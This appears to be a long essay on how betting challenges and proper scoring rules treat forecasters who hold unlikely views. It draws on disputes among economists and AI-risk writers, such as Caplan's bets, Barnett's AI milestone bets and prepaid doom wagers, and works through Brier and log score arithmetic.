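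The AI researcher Richard Ngo downvoted the post and replied to it. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that people without a mixed record have mostly never made any big claims, largely because they couldn't have come up with the early insights. For anyone breaking new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo thought that audits like Garfinkel's favour people who are "quieter and say fewer useful things", and people who report their all-things-considered credences rather than their personal ones, which is essentially Diamond's distinction between belief and opinion. A community that judges people this way ends up deferring to people who defer to others, while those who think originally in public lose influence.

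Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but answered that this is a separate question from whether his credences deserve unusual weight. He said that by 2022 the community no longer had much doubt that it should take AI risk seriously, and that what mattered was whether the probability of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about Yudkowsky's estimate of doom. Yudkowsky was close to certain rather than offering a long shot, and other people were relying on his estimate when they decided how worried to be. Someone who had given each of Yudkowsky's failed predictions a 10% chance would have lost little credibility in the same audit. Garfinkel adds in a footnote that people who talk about strange and extreme things are often easier to take seriously if they express significant uncertainty. But Ngo's point about quiet people still holds,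 because a reader who counts misses and ignores the stated probabilities will prefer someone who never said anything.

They also disagreed about how much exact credences matter. Ngo thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that this approach suits researchers better than people who have to make decisions now. Preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one possible future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of them if the risk from AI is below 50%.

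Ngo replied that people should correct Yudkowsky's worldview for overconfidence and then give it significant weight. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks the key claims behind his research are 90% likely to be correct and Ngo thinks they are 10% likely. A funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and give Ngo's view the rest:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is about double the 10% the funder would have used without Yudkowsky. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI work, so he didn't think it would often lead a funder to reject work it would otherwise have funded.

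For the dissenter at 10%, however, the weight her estimate gets could decide whether the inquiry is funded. In the earlier example, the inquiry was worth its cost only if the hypothesis had at least a 5% chance of being true. A funder who gives her 10% estimate 30% of the weight and the field's 1% estimate the rest arrives at 3.7%, and declines. She would need about 44% of the weight to get the inquiry funded, and she is unlikely to get that much if people trust her estimates less because an earlier long shot failed.

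### Whom to read and whom to trust

The blogger Scott Alexander had already made a general case for tolerating misses in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He thought coming up with an original idea is much harder than judging one, so someone with one good original idea and ninety-nine terrible ones deserves more of a reader's time than someone who is never badly wrong and never surprising. He borrowed the term "positive selection" for ruling a thinker in because of a single good idea, as opposed to ruling them out because of a single bad one. Isaac Newton, for example, spent half his time on Bible codes, and physicists adopted his theory of gravity and ignored the codes.

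The essay opens with a thought experiment, which also appears on the SSC Podcast (2019). A black box produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half as important as relativity. Alexander thought the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, and guessed that it still would at a success rate of 10% or 1%. Even 0.1% seemed pretty good to him.

The box is valuable because its owner can test the hypotheses it produces. If 0.1% of them are true, she has to run about a thousand tests to find each true one, which is fine if the tests are easy and every success is as important as relativity. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a box would be worth using at a 10% success rate but not at 1%. Some ideas about AI risk are hard to test, or can't be tested before the danger arrives. For those ideas, it matters a good deal whether the person proposing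 them can tell one with a 10% chance of being true from one with a 1% chance.

Alexander was also mostly concerned with whose ideas to consider. His example, which Stafforini quotes, was people who said they had lost all respect for the psychologist Steven Pinker because of his remarks on AI. Garfinkel could agree with Alexander, since he called it highly worthwhile to read and reflect on Yudkowsky's arguments. A reader can consider Yudkowsky's ideas and still check his record before adopting his probabilities.

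### Objecting to the odds or to the pressure

The critics' objection has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that only the default of even odds does harm, and people can avoid it by offering a dissenter odds that match her credence. Hanson and Caplan could accept this without giving up much, because both already think people should bet at odds. The strong version is that nobody should press thinkers to bet at all. Cowen and Diamond both took this view. Diamond thought it undesirable for intellectuals to bet on their ideas and regarded markets only as less bad.

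Another Overcoming Bias commenter gave a reason for the strong version that applies even at fair odds. Someone who loses a bet on the conventional view loses little status, because everyone else thought the same, but someone who loses a bet against it seems to have been confident in a wrong idea. Few people bet a large part of their wealth, so the status may matter more than the money. A dissenter who bets at 9 to 1 can break even in cash by winning one bet in ten, but she breaks even in status only if each win raises it nine times as much as each loss lowers it. The commenter admitted that this might not be how things work, and asked only that defenders of betting consider the possibility.

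Scott Sumner, the economist who complained on Econlib about people who treat a refusal to bet as insincere, had other reasons for not betting. Before the 2024 election he gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, when by his recollection betting markets gave 25% to 30%. If his estimate was right, a bet at those prices would have returned an average profit of at least two-thirds of his stake. He didn't bet because a small win wasn't worth the bother of opening an account, and he was too risk averse to bet a large sum that was also his wife's money. Trump won the popular vote. Sumner also worried about a "cult of prediction" in economics. He doesn't think he is good at predicting big swings in total spending, but he believes he knows how to prevent them. An alignment researcher might reasonably say the same about AI failures.

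### Where the two camps disagree about facts

People disagree about what a refusal to bet reveals. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado acknowledged that betting has drawbacks but thought the expected winnings should often outweigh them, so observers can learn something when a person refuses. Caplan goes further in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, arguing that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. Sumner's refusal is a counterexample to Caplan's claim as a general rule, though Dourado's milder claim could still be true on average. What a refusal reveals also depends on the terms offered. If challengers usually offer even odds, a dissenter's refusal reveals very little, but critics and defenders of betting have different impressions of how often challengers offer such odds.

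People also disagree about what a winning betting record measures. A reader of Econlib thought that Caplan essentially bets on the status quo and finds people to take the other side. Caplan grants on Bet On It that the betting norm favours the legal status quo, although he was writing about legislation and liked the result. If the reader is right, Caplan's wins are good evidence that he knows how slowly most things change, but much weaker evidence that he would recognise a real break with the past, which many hypotheses about AI risk predict.

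Supporters and critics of the betting norm both expect it to silence some people, but they disagree about whom. On Econlib, Caplan praised it for "spurring frivolous voices to silence themselves", so that serious thinkers could hear each other. The critics expect it to silence serious people with improbable ideas too. In these exchanges, neither side had counted how many people of either kind fell silent. Ngo's argument also assumes that people with original ideas about AI tend to have worse forecasting records than cautious people do. The critics' greatest fear is that researchers will drop unlikely hypotheses altogether, but that depends on whether the pressure changes what people work on as well as what they say in public.

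## What even-odds and negotiated wagers do to an unlikely view

We can check Diamond's complaint about even odds using the dissenter from the earlier example, who gives her hypothesis a 10% chance while her colleagues give it 1%. Suppose one of them challenges her to stake $100 against his $100. By her own estimate she would win one time in ten, so she expects to lose $80. Betting against the hypothesis, she would expect to gain $80 and her colleague would expect to gain $98, so both want that side and there is no bet. If she declines, an onlooker learns only that her credence is below 50%, which she had already said.

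### Agreeing on a price

Suppose instead that she pays her colleague $4 for his promise to give her $100 if the hypothesis proves true. She estimates that the promise is worth $10, so she expects to gain $6. He estimates that it is worth $1, so he expects to gain $3. Any price between $1 and $10 leaves both expecting a profit, and their expected profits always total $9.

The colleague has less reason to bother than she does. To be sure of paying if he loses, he has to set aside $96 to win $4. His expected gain is about 3% of the money he sets aside, and he may have to wait years for it. Traders in prediction markets face the same difficulty. Even if she paid the full $10 and gave up her own expected profit, he would expect to make only $9 on $90. Two people who gave a claim 55% and 46% would also have $9 of expected profit to share, but each would put up only about $50.

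If she pays $4, onlookers can infer that her credence is at least 4%, but not that it is 10%. In the earlier example, the inquiry was worth its cost only if the hypothesis had at least a 5% chance of being true, so a funder who saw her pay $4 still wouldn't know whether she thought the inquiry worthwhile. If she paid $7, the funder could infer that she did. Her expected gain would fall from $6 to $3, and her colleague would be happier to sell. A dissenter who bets to persuade people should therefore offer to pay more than one who bets to make money.

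### How Caplan won 24 bets in a row

Caplan has bet on the likelier side at even odds more successfully than anyone else in this debate. Barnett counted 24 straight wins by early 2023 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. When the streak stood at 20, Sumner reviewed the bets for Econlib and judged that the average bet was close to even odds. The chance of calling 20 coin tosses correctly is about one in a million, but Sumner thought he would have won about 16 of the bets himself just by taking the more sensible side.

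Much depends on how lopsided the bets were. A bettor with an 80% chance of winning each one, roughly what Sumner's estimate implies, would win all 20 only about 1% of the time. With a 95% chance on each, the bettor would win all 20 about 36% of the time. Richard Hanania commented under Sumner's post that Caplan picks his opponents, and *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* likewise credited Caplan with good judgement about which bets to take.

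Some of Caplan's opponents accepted very poor odds. Caplan (2016) listed a bet in which Steve Pearlstein staked $50 at even odds on Ted Cruz winning the Republican presidential nomination. A reader of Econlib (2016) wondered why anyone would do that when a prediction market was offering 10 to 1. If the market was right, Pearlstein's expected loss was about $41. In 2011, the economist David Henderson bet Caplan $100, also at even odds, that the share of young American adults enrolled in four-year colleges would fall by more than a tenth by 2019. Henderson (2022) reported that it rose instead, from 29.6% to 30.4%. One of his readers concluded that anyone betting on a major change should demand much better odds.

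Caplan nearly lost at least one bet. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 30 days after he won. Readers of Bet On It still argue about what this proved. His opponent had expected the EU to fall apart, which hasn't happened, so Caplan was arguably right about their real disagreement but lucky with the event they chose as a proxy for it.

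In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan attributes his wins to starting from long-run averages and seeking out people who say that this time is different. This is a good way to catch exaggeration but a poor way to find out whether a 10% estimate is too high, because someone who bets against long shots at even odds will usually win whether or not the estimates are sound. If he bets against ten unrelated hypotheses that each have a 10% chance of being true, he wins all ten bets about 35% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, he wins all ten about 90% of the time. Ten wins in a row would therefore favour the 1% estimate by a factor of only 2.6.

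A tally of wins and losses also leaves out the odds. Cowen once took the long-odds side of a bet with Caplan about unemployment and lost. A commenter on a post by Caplan (2016) pointed out that the bet made sense for Cowen if his chance of winning was above 9%, and said that anyone who expects to lose nine times in ten should shrug off a loss. According to another commenter, Cowen instead complained that the ending had become a matter of the bettors' relative status. Some readers thought Caplan had gloated, though others noted that he had commended Cowen for betting at all. This is only one case, but it is what critics of betting would expect when someone backs an unlikely claim at suitable odds.

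After winning his 21st bet, Caplan asked on Econlib what would confirm a person's superior judgment if such a streak did not. Profit at the agreed odds would be a better test for people who hold unlikely views. A forecaster whose 10% estimates were perfectly accurate would break even by that measure but look hopeless in a list of wins and losses.

### The exam bet

Caplan's method failed him on AI. In January 2023 he reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, bet him $500 at even odds that by January 30, 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms. Caplan would grade the exams, and Barnett could appeal to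 Tabarrok.

About two months after Caplan and Barnett made the bet, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that base rates had clearly failed him. He had expected a roughly equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had been a coin toss between the two grades, Barnett's chance of winning would have been about 11%. Caplan now put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, but he didn't concede. By July he thought Barnett would probably win, although the terms allow the bet to run until 2029.

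A reader of *AI Bet!* had warned Caplan that anyone who relies on base rates will be right about new technologies at least 95% of the time, but will miss every transformative one until it is obvious. Even odds suited Barnett because he thought he would probably win. Someone who gave AI a 30% chance of passing would have been nearer the truth than Caplan, but she would have had to turn the bet down, and nobody would have given her credit afterwards.

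### Betting on a related claim

Barnett had earlier taken the other side of a bet about AI progress. In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30% and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They listed seven milestones, including a score above 80% on every task in MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They would bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or make the same bet for 2030 if the challenger staked three dollars to win one.

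Taking the even-odds bet required a credence above 50%, and taking the 2030 bet required one above 75%. A commenter objected that neither offer contradicted a claim that short timelines were 30% likely. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave short timelines 30% should give the milestones much more. The commenter agreed that the number should be higher but saw no reason for it to exceed 70%. Both arguments are reasonable, so a person could have believed the original post and still declined both bets.

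Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett's $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against Barnett's $500 for 2030. In the 2030 bet, Barnett backed a claim he thought was probably false, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Then an AI system did unexpectedly well on MATH, a set of competition problems that was one of the seven milestones. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were easy, and lowered his estimated chances of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. With those chances, he would only break even on average on both bets.

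Barnett still worried that people would say he had been deeply wrong and that "my credibility will blow up if I lose", although he had never been very confident of winning. Another user told him that making the bet was virtuous and would not hurt him much. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded in December. Barnett seems to have kept his reputation, and readers thanked him for explaining what he had got wrong. His worry is still good evidence that bettors expect people to remember a loss without remembering the odds.

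The concession didn't settle the original argument either. When a reader told Barnett he should now accept the short-timelines hypothesis, he disagreed because he thought AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it transformed the world. His median date for that transformation had moved a long way, from about 2070 to 2047, but it was still far later than the three to seven years in the post.

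Challengers can also offer odds that match someone's stated probability but apply them to a different claim. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, quoted someone who saw a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The commenter proposed matching odds of 3 to 1, so the person would either lose $1,000 or gain $3,000. But the bet was on whether employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of 2027, which would also require employers to adopt the AI and dismiss people quickly. At 25%, a bet on the AI itself would only have broken even on average. If employment collapsed that soon in half the cases where the AI arrived, the person would lose $500 on average.

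### What the odds have been in practice

Bettors on AI have increasingly agreed on unequal stakes. In July 2023, Barnett made a second bet with Caplan, which Caplan (2023) described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output rises to at least 130% of its previous peak within a single year before 2043. He staked $500 against Caplan's $2,000, and both sums will grow with the S&P 500, because $2,000 would be trivial in a world that rich.

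In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan announced a wager with Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two organisations that direct charitable money. Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse, so he wins if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling in twenty years would take average growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every earlier twenty-year period in history. He trusted Caplan enough to let him judge the result.

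| Event | Backer's stake | Opponent's stake | Implied probability | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of seven AI milestones by 2026 | Tomás B., $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 50% | Both opponents conceded in 2023 |
| The same milestones by 2030 | Helm-Burger, $1,500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 75% | Both opponents conceded in 2023 |
| An AI gets As on five of six Caplan midterms by January 2029 | Barnett, $500 | Caplan, $500 | 50% | Caplan expected to lose by July 2023 |
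| World output up 30% in a year by 2043 | Barnett, $500 | Caplan, $2,000 | 20% | Open |
| World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | Karnofsky, $1,000 | Caplan, $5,000 | 16.7% | Open |
| AI market crash by the end of 2026 | Remmelt, $5,000 | Abramovitch, $25,000 | 16.7% | Remmelt has almost certainly lost |
| US output per person up 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, $60,000 | Moll and Ho, $240,000 | 20% | Open |

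Four of these seven bets are at 4 to 1 or 5 to 1, so Diamond was too pessimistic about people's ability to negotiate odds. One reader of Bet On It was very happy that the Karnofsky bet wasn't at even odds, unlike many of Caplan's earlier bets. Another, who put Karnofsky's chances at about 10%, said the bet would have been dumb at 50–50.

But none of the implied probabilities falls below one in six (16.7%). At those odds, a dissenter with a 10% credence would expect to lose $40 for every $100 she staked. Bettors can agree on odds that imply a lower probability. In a comment on Caplan (2017), a post about a bet with Yudkowsky, a reader mentioned having paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. The implied probability is 1%. The reader could get those odds because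 Yudkowsky was nearly certain that such an AI would destroy the world, and because the reader trusted him to pay many years later.

The person with the unlikely view may also have to accept much worse terms in negotiation. Remmelt first offered to risk $3,125 to win $25,000, which implies about 11%, but ended up risking $5,000 for the same prize. He also gave way on what would count as a crash. He thought investment in AI would probably collapse while subscription revenues largely held up, and he had suggested measures such as venture capital deals and Anthropic's valuation. Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates or tariffs could move. The criteria they settled on in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* were all about revenue, and a commenter asked how Remmelt could win in the scenario he thought most plausible. Remmelt replied that he had asked for high odds, "so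 there's a trade-off here". His loss is therefore weak evidence against the crash he predicted, especially since he had expected it by 2029, not 2026.

The parties to the 2026 growth bet had an easier time because they disagreed about something governments measure. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* divides it into three bets between pairs of people, all at 4 to 1. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. MacAskill might value such a donation more or less in a fast-growing economy than now, so even carefully negotiated odds are only a rough guide to his credence.

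People tend to infer too much from these odds. One reader of Bet On It took the stakes to mean that Karnofsky's credence was between one in six and one half. If he was betting for the money, his credence was at least one in six, but it could have been above one half, since someone who was 90% sure would also gladly take 5 to 1 odds. The reader presumably thought that someone so confident would have offered Caplan better terms. But bettors don't have to do that, and those who bargain well will appear less confident than they are.

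### Reasons to refuse a good price

A dissenter might refuse to pay $4 for a bet she values at $10. The blogger Noah Smith gave one reason when he criticized Tabarrok's slogan about bets and bullshit. He argued that the risk of a bet depends on everything else a person stands to gain or lose, a point LessWrong users discussed under *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. Stephen Hawking, for instance, spent years studying black holes and then bet that they didn't exist. If they did, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing, and if they didn't, winning would be some consolation.

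An AI researcher may be in Hawking's position. If her hypothesis proves true, she will probably also gain funding, job offers and a reputation for foresight, so she will need money less. If a dollar would then be worth only half as much to her, the most she should pay for the $100 promise falls from $10 to about $5.26. If it would be worth only a fifth as much, the limit is about $2.17, and she should refuse to pay $4 even though her credence is still 10%. The limit also falls if the hypothesis is about a disaster in which money would be of little use. Several people raised this objection to Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, because a person who expected dangerous AI soon had little reason to lock up cash until 2030 for a 33% return.

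She might also wonder why anyone wants to sell. Suppose she thinks a colleague is three times as likely to make the offer if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, perhaps because he has seen unpublished results. If he makes it, her credence should fall from 10% to about 3.6%, and the bet no longer looks profitable. An opponent with a famous record is especially discouraging. A commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* advised people who like the terms Caplan proposes to think extra carefully. The advice is sensible, but it means a bettor's reputation can scare off opponents whose views are sound.

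On Econlib, Sumner gives more personal reasons for not betting. He dislikes risk, feels bad for a friend who loses $50 to him, and expects that if he won one public bet, internet trolls would pester him to make more. He also knows that he would pay his own debts but can't be sure that a stranger would, which gives the stranger an advantage in any bet. At $4, though, the dissenter would still expect to make money as long as the chance of her colleague paying was above 40%.

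Caplan would be right to find some refusals suspicious. Another commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* often asks people who call something certain to stake $100 against $10. They turn out to be much less sure than they sounded, and sometimes mean about 70%. A reader of Sumner's post added that friends who try to write down a bet often discover that they don't disagree. Neither benefit requires anyone to pay. But the people in the first example refused odds that anyone who was certain would take. To draw the same conclusion about someone who claims 10%, a challenger would have to offer her a price well below $10, on the claim she actually made, for a sum small enough that risk hardly matters.

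### Prepaid bets on the end of the world

In Caplan's bets on the end of the world, the optimist pays first. In 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, so a pessimist who correctly predicted a catastrophe with survivors would lose.

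Ignoring interest, this is an even-odds bet, as is Caplan's later bet with Colbourn. Someone who gives doom a 10% chance would expect to lose $80 on Yudkowsky's terms, and Caplan couldn't tell from her refusal whether she put the chance at 1%, 10% or 40%.

Interest makes it even harder to tell from the bets what the bettors believe. Caplan described the Yudkowsky bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate he could double his money by 2030 without betting. Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He suggested that the real purpose was for two prominent people to go on record. But Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in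 2016 and had seen Caplan win all of his own, so he thought he might as well try to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

Sumner's question came up again in 2024, over a larger bet. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all*, Grilo (2024) reports transferring €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn will repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. This is equivalent to borrowing at about 21% a year after inflation. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman called it a bad bet for Colbourn, who could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid perhaps €15,000 after four years.

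This objection applies to any prepaid doom bet. An ordinary lender doesn't get the money back after human extinction either, so a pessimist should prefer the cheaper loan, however likely she thinks extinction is. Other commenters pointed out that if Colbourn set aside enough money to be sure of repaying Grilo, he would gain nothing even if the world ended, because he would die with the money unspent.

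Colbourn said that banks won't lend to him because he has no stable income, and that the loans he could get against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. He put the chance of doom at 50–60%, expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and thought that money for PauseAI would do far more good in 2024 than in 2028. But he said that his major motivation was to show people he was serious, and he would have preferred to bet against someone who dismissed AI risk altogether. His willingness to risk real money suggests that he is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence for his 50–60% estimate, because his desire for publicity, his investments and his difficulty getting bank loans would all have led him to accept worse terms.

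A low credence would barely affect the terms of such a bet. On the $250 that Caplan paid Colbourn, someone with a credence of 1% would break even by promising to repay about $253, compared with $278 for someone at 10%. The difference is less than three percentage points of interest a year until 2030, which is smaller than the gap between the 10% and 15% rates that Colbourn mentioned for a single kind of loan. On the Yudkowsky bet, which lasts thirteen years, a credence of 10% would justify interest of less than 1% a year. Lenders seldom offer individuals multi-year unsecured loans at rates this low, so an optimist could earn more by lending to somebody else.

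## How proper scoring rules treat unlikely views

Unlike a bet, a scoring rule doesn't require a dissenter to find an opponent. She states a probability, and when the question resolves, her score depends only on that probability and the outcome.

Some scoring rules discourage dissenters from reporting the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a naive rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. On rolls of a fair die, someone who gives a six its true chance of about 17% would average 0.72 points, but someone who says 5% would average 0.80. A dissenter who believes 10% would expect to score best under this rule by saying 0%, whereas a proper scoring rule would give her no reason to say anything but 10%.

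### The Brier score and the log score

Let *p* be the probability a forecaster states, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common proper rules are:

- Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²
- Log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Both scores are written here as penalties, so lower is better. The log penalty is measured in bits and rises by one bit each time a forecaster halves the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Some platforms reverse the sign or use natural logarithms, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.

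To see why honesty is best under the Brier score, suppose her true credence is *q* and she states *p*. Her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is the square of the gap between the probability she reports and the one she believes, so it is zero only if she reports what she believes. Under the log score, her expected penalty is −*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*). Its slope is proportional to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *q*/*p*, which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the penalty is again lowest at *p* = *q*.

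A dissenter who believes 10% but says 50% to get attention expects to score worse than if she had said 10%, by 0.16 under the Brier score or 0.53 bits under the logarithmic score. This penalty is Tabarrok's tax on exaggeration, and it applies whether or not anyone challenges her. The rules also penalize her for hiding her view. If she says 1% to fit in with her colleagues, she expects to lose 0.0081, or 0.21 bits.

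Proper rules, though, reward Diamond only for reporting what she would call her belief. If she reached 10% partly by deferring to her colleagues, the rules give her no reason to mention that her own analysis points to 40%.

### The dissenter against her field

| | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Log, if true | Log, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter (10%) | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
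| Field (1%) | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Dissenter's position | 0.170 ahead | 0.0099 behind | 3.32 bits ahead | 0.14 bits behind |

If a forecaster gives unlikely hypotheses a 10% chance each and her colleagues give them 1%, her relative score depends on which probability is right. If 10% is right, she outscores her colleagues by an average of 0.0081 per question under the Brier score, or 0.21 bits under the log score. If 1% is right, she trails them by an average of 0.0081, or 0.10 bits. She falls only slightly behind each time a hypothesis fails, and one success makes up for 17 failures under the Brier score or 24 under the log score.

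The two rules can rank the forecasters differently when the true rate lies between their estimates. If hypotheses like hers come true 5% of the time, the break-even rate for the inquiry in the earlier example, the Brier score slightly favours the field because 5% is closer to 1% than to 10% in percentage points. The log score favours the dissenter because it is more sensitive to ratios, and 5% is half her figure but five times the field's.

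Whether to compare forecasts by ratio or by percentage points depends on how people will use them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the example of two groups that put the risk of human extinction from AI at 3% and 0.3%. Multiplying those figures by the same cost gives answers that differ by a factor of ten. He thought percentage points matter more to a policymaker who wants to bring a risk below some fixed level. The decision about the dissenter's inquiry involves multiplying the risk by a cost, so the ratio is the better comparison there.

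At still lower probabilities, the Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasters. When an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets a Brier penalty only 0.018 larger than one who said 1%, but a log penalty 3.32 bits larger. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends log-based rules for this reason, and adds that under the Brier score a forecaster can call an event impossible, see it happen and still recover. Under the log score, her penalty would be infinite. Metaculus prefers log scores for a similar reason, because it wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

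### How many questions it takes

The dissenter's gain of 0.21 bits is an average, and she may wait a long time to see it. On a single question, she scores worse than her field 90% of the time even if her probability is right. If she and her colleagues disagree in the same way, 10% against 1%, on ten independent questions, she still has a 35% chance of trailing after all ten resolve, because there is a 35% chance that none of the events happens.

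| Independent questions | She trails though 10% is right: Brier | She trails though 10% is right: log | She leads though 1% is right: Brier | She leads though 1% is right: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 22 | 34% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 100 | 6% | 1% | 0.05% | 2% |

After 22 questions, a single success is enough to put her ahead under the log score, while she needs two under the Brier score. But if her colleagues were right, she would still have a one in five chance of finishing ahead under the log score. With so few questions, neither rule can reliably distinguish a sound 10% forecast from an inflated one.

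Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes on the order of 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, needed nine months to do it. Someone who forecasts elections and oil prices can feasibly answer 100 questions, but a researcher with an unusual idea about AI is unlikely to have 100 separate long shots that resolve within a year.

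A contrarian is more likely to have one thesis and many predictions that follow from it than many independent views. Suppose she gives each of 22 predictions a 10% chance where her field gives 1%, and all of them come true if her thesis is right and none do if it is wrong. By her own estimate, there is a 90% chance that she will finish three bits behind her field and onlookers will see 22 misses. If the questions were independent, 22 misses would favour the field's estimates over hers by a factor of about eight. Because all 22 depend on the same thesis, the misses favour the field by a factor of only 1.1, the same as one miss. Metaculus partly corrects for this in its tournaments by giving less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

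Sceptics can also build a good record because most unlikely things don't happen. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, this was partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not occur. Someone who ignores real 10% risks looks like an expert over a short run, though a proper scoring rule would penalize them over enough questions.

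### Prizes for the best score

All this assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, but many want to win. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one, even under a proper scoring rule.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

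The dissenter would face the same temptation in the other direction. In a one-question contest against a colleague who says 1%, if she reports her real estimate of 10%, she wins only if her hypothesis is true, which she thinks is 10% likely. Her best strategy is to report a lower probability than the sceptic, such as 0.5%, because she then wins whenever the hypothesis is false, which she thinks is 90% likely.

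Against a large field, she might do the opposite. If a hundred colleagues forecast near zero, joining them gives her roughly a 1% chance of winning, while a higher forecast gives her 10%. But any number above everyone else's wins if the event happens, so she could equally say 60%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which contestants accept a worse expected score to make their scores more variable. Contests of this kind can encourage unusual forecasts, but nobody can infer a person's credence from those forecasts.

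Real competitors do this. Andrew Landgraf, who won the data-science site Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, said he modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. The Good Judgment Project also rewarded rank by giving superforecaster status to its top 2%, and public leaderboards reward it too. Forecasters who answer many questions have less to gain from such gambles, but they still have some incentive to take them.

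Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks a single winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the better scorer's chance is 50% plus half the gap between their scores. The dissenter would win 58.5% of the time if her hypothesis were true and 49.5% of the time if it were false. She has no reason to lie, but if her 10% estimate is right, her overall chance of beating someone whose estimate is off by a factor of ten is only 50.4%.

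With many independent events, organisers can run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The better forecaster will almost certainly win if there are enough events. With a 50.4% chance of winning each lottery, though, the dissenter would need about 25,000 events to have a 90% chance of winning the contest.

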